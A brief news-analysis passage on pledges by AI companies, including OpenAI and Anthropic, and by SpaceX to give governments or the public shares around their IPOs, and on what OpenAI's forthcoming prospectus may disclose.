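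Trump does not appear to have made a firmer commitment since his October remark to *TIME*. OpenAI has not publicly renewed its 5 percent offer either.

Anthropic's share-offering filing reserves no class of stock for a government, so a public fund would presumably have to hold the same Class A or Class N shares as other investors. Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund a month before its November IPO, so people who bought shares in the IPO could have known about it. SpaceX's investors had less warning, because the company went public in June and Musk first promised shares to children in October.

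OpenAI does not appear to have published its prospectus yet. The securities regulator's rules require it to do so at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. A binding promise to give the government 5 percent would be important enough to require disclosure, so if OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 as planned, the prospectus should show whether it has made one.
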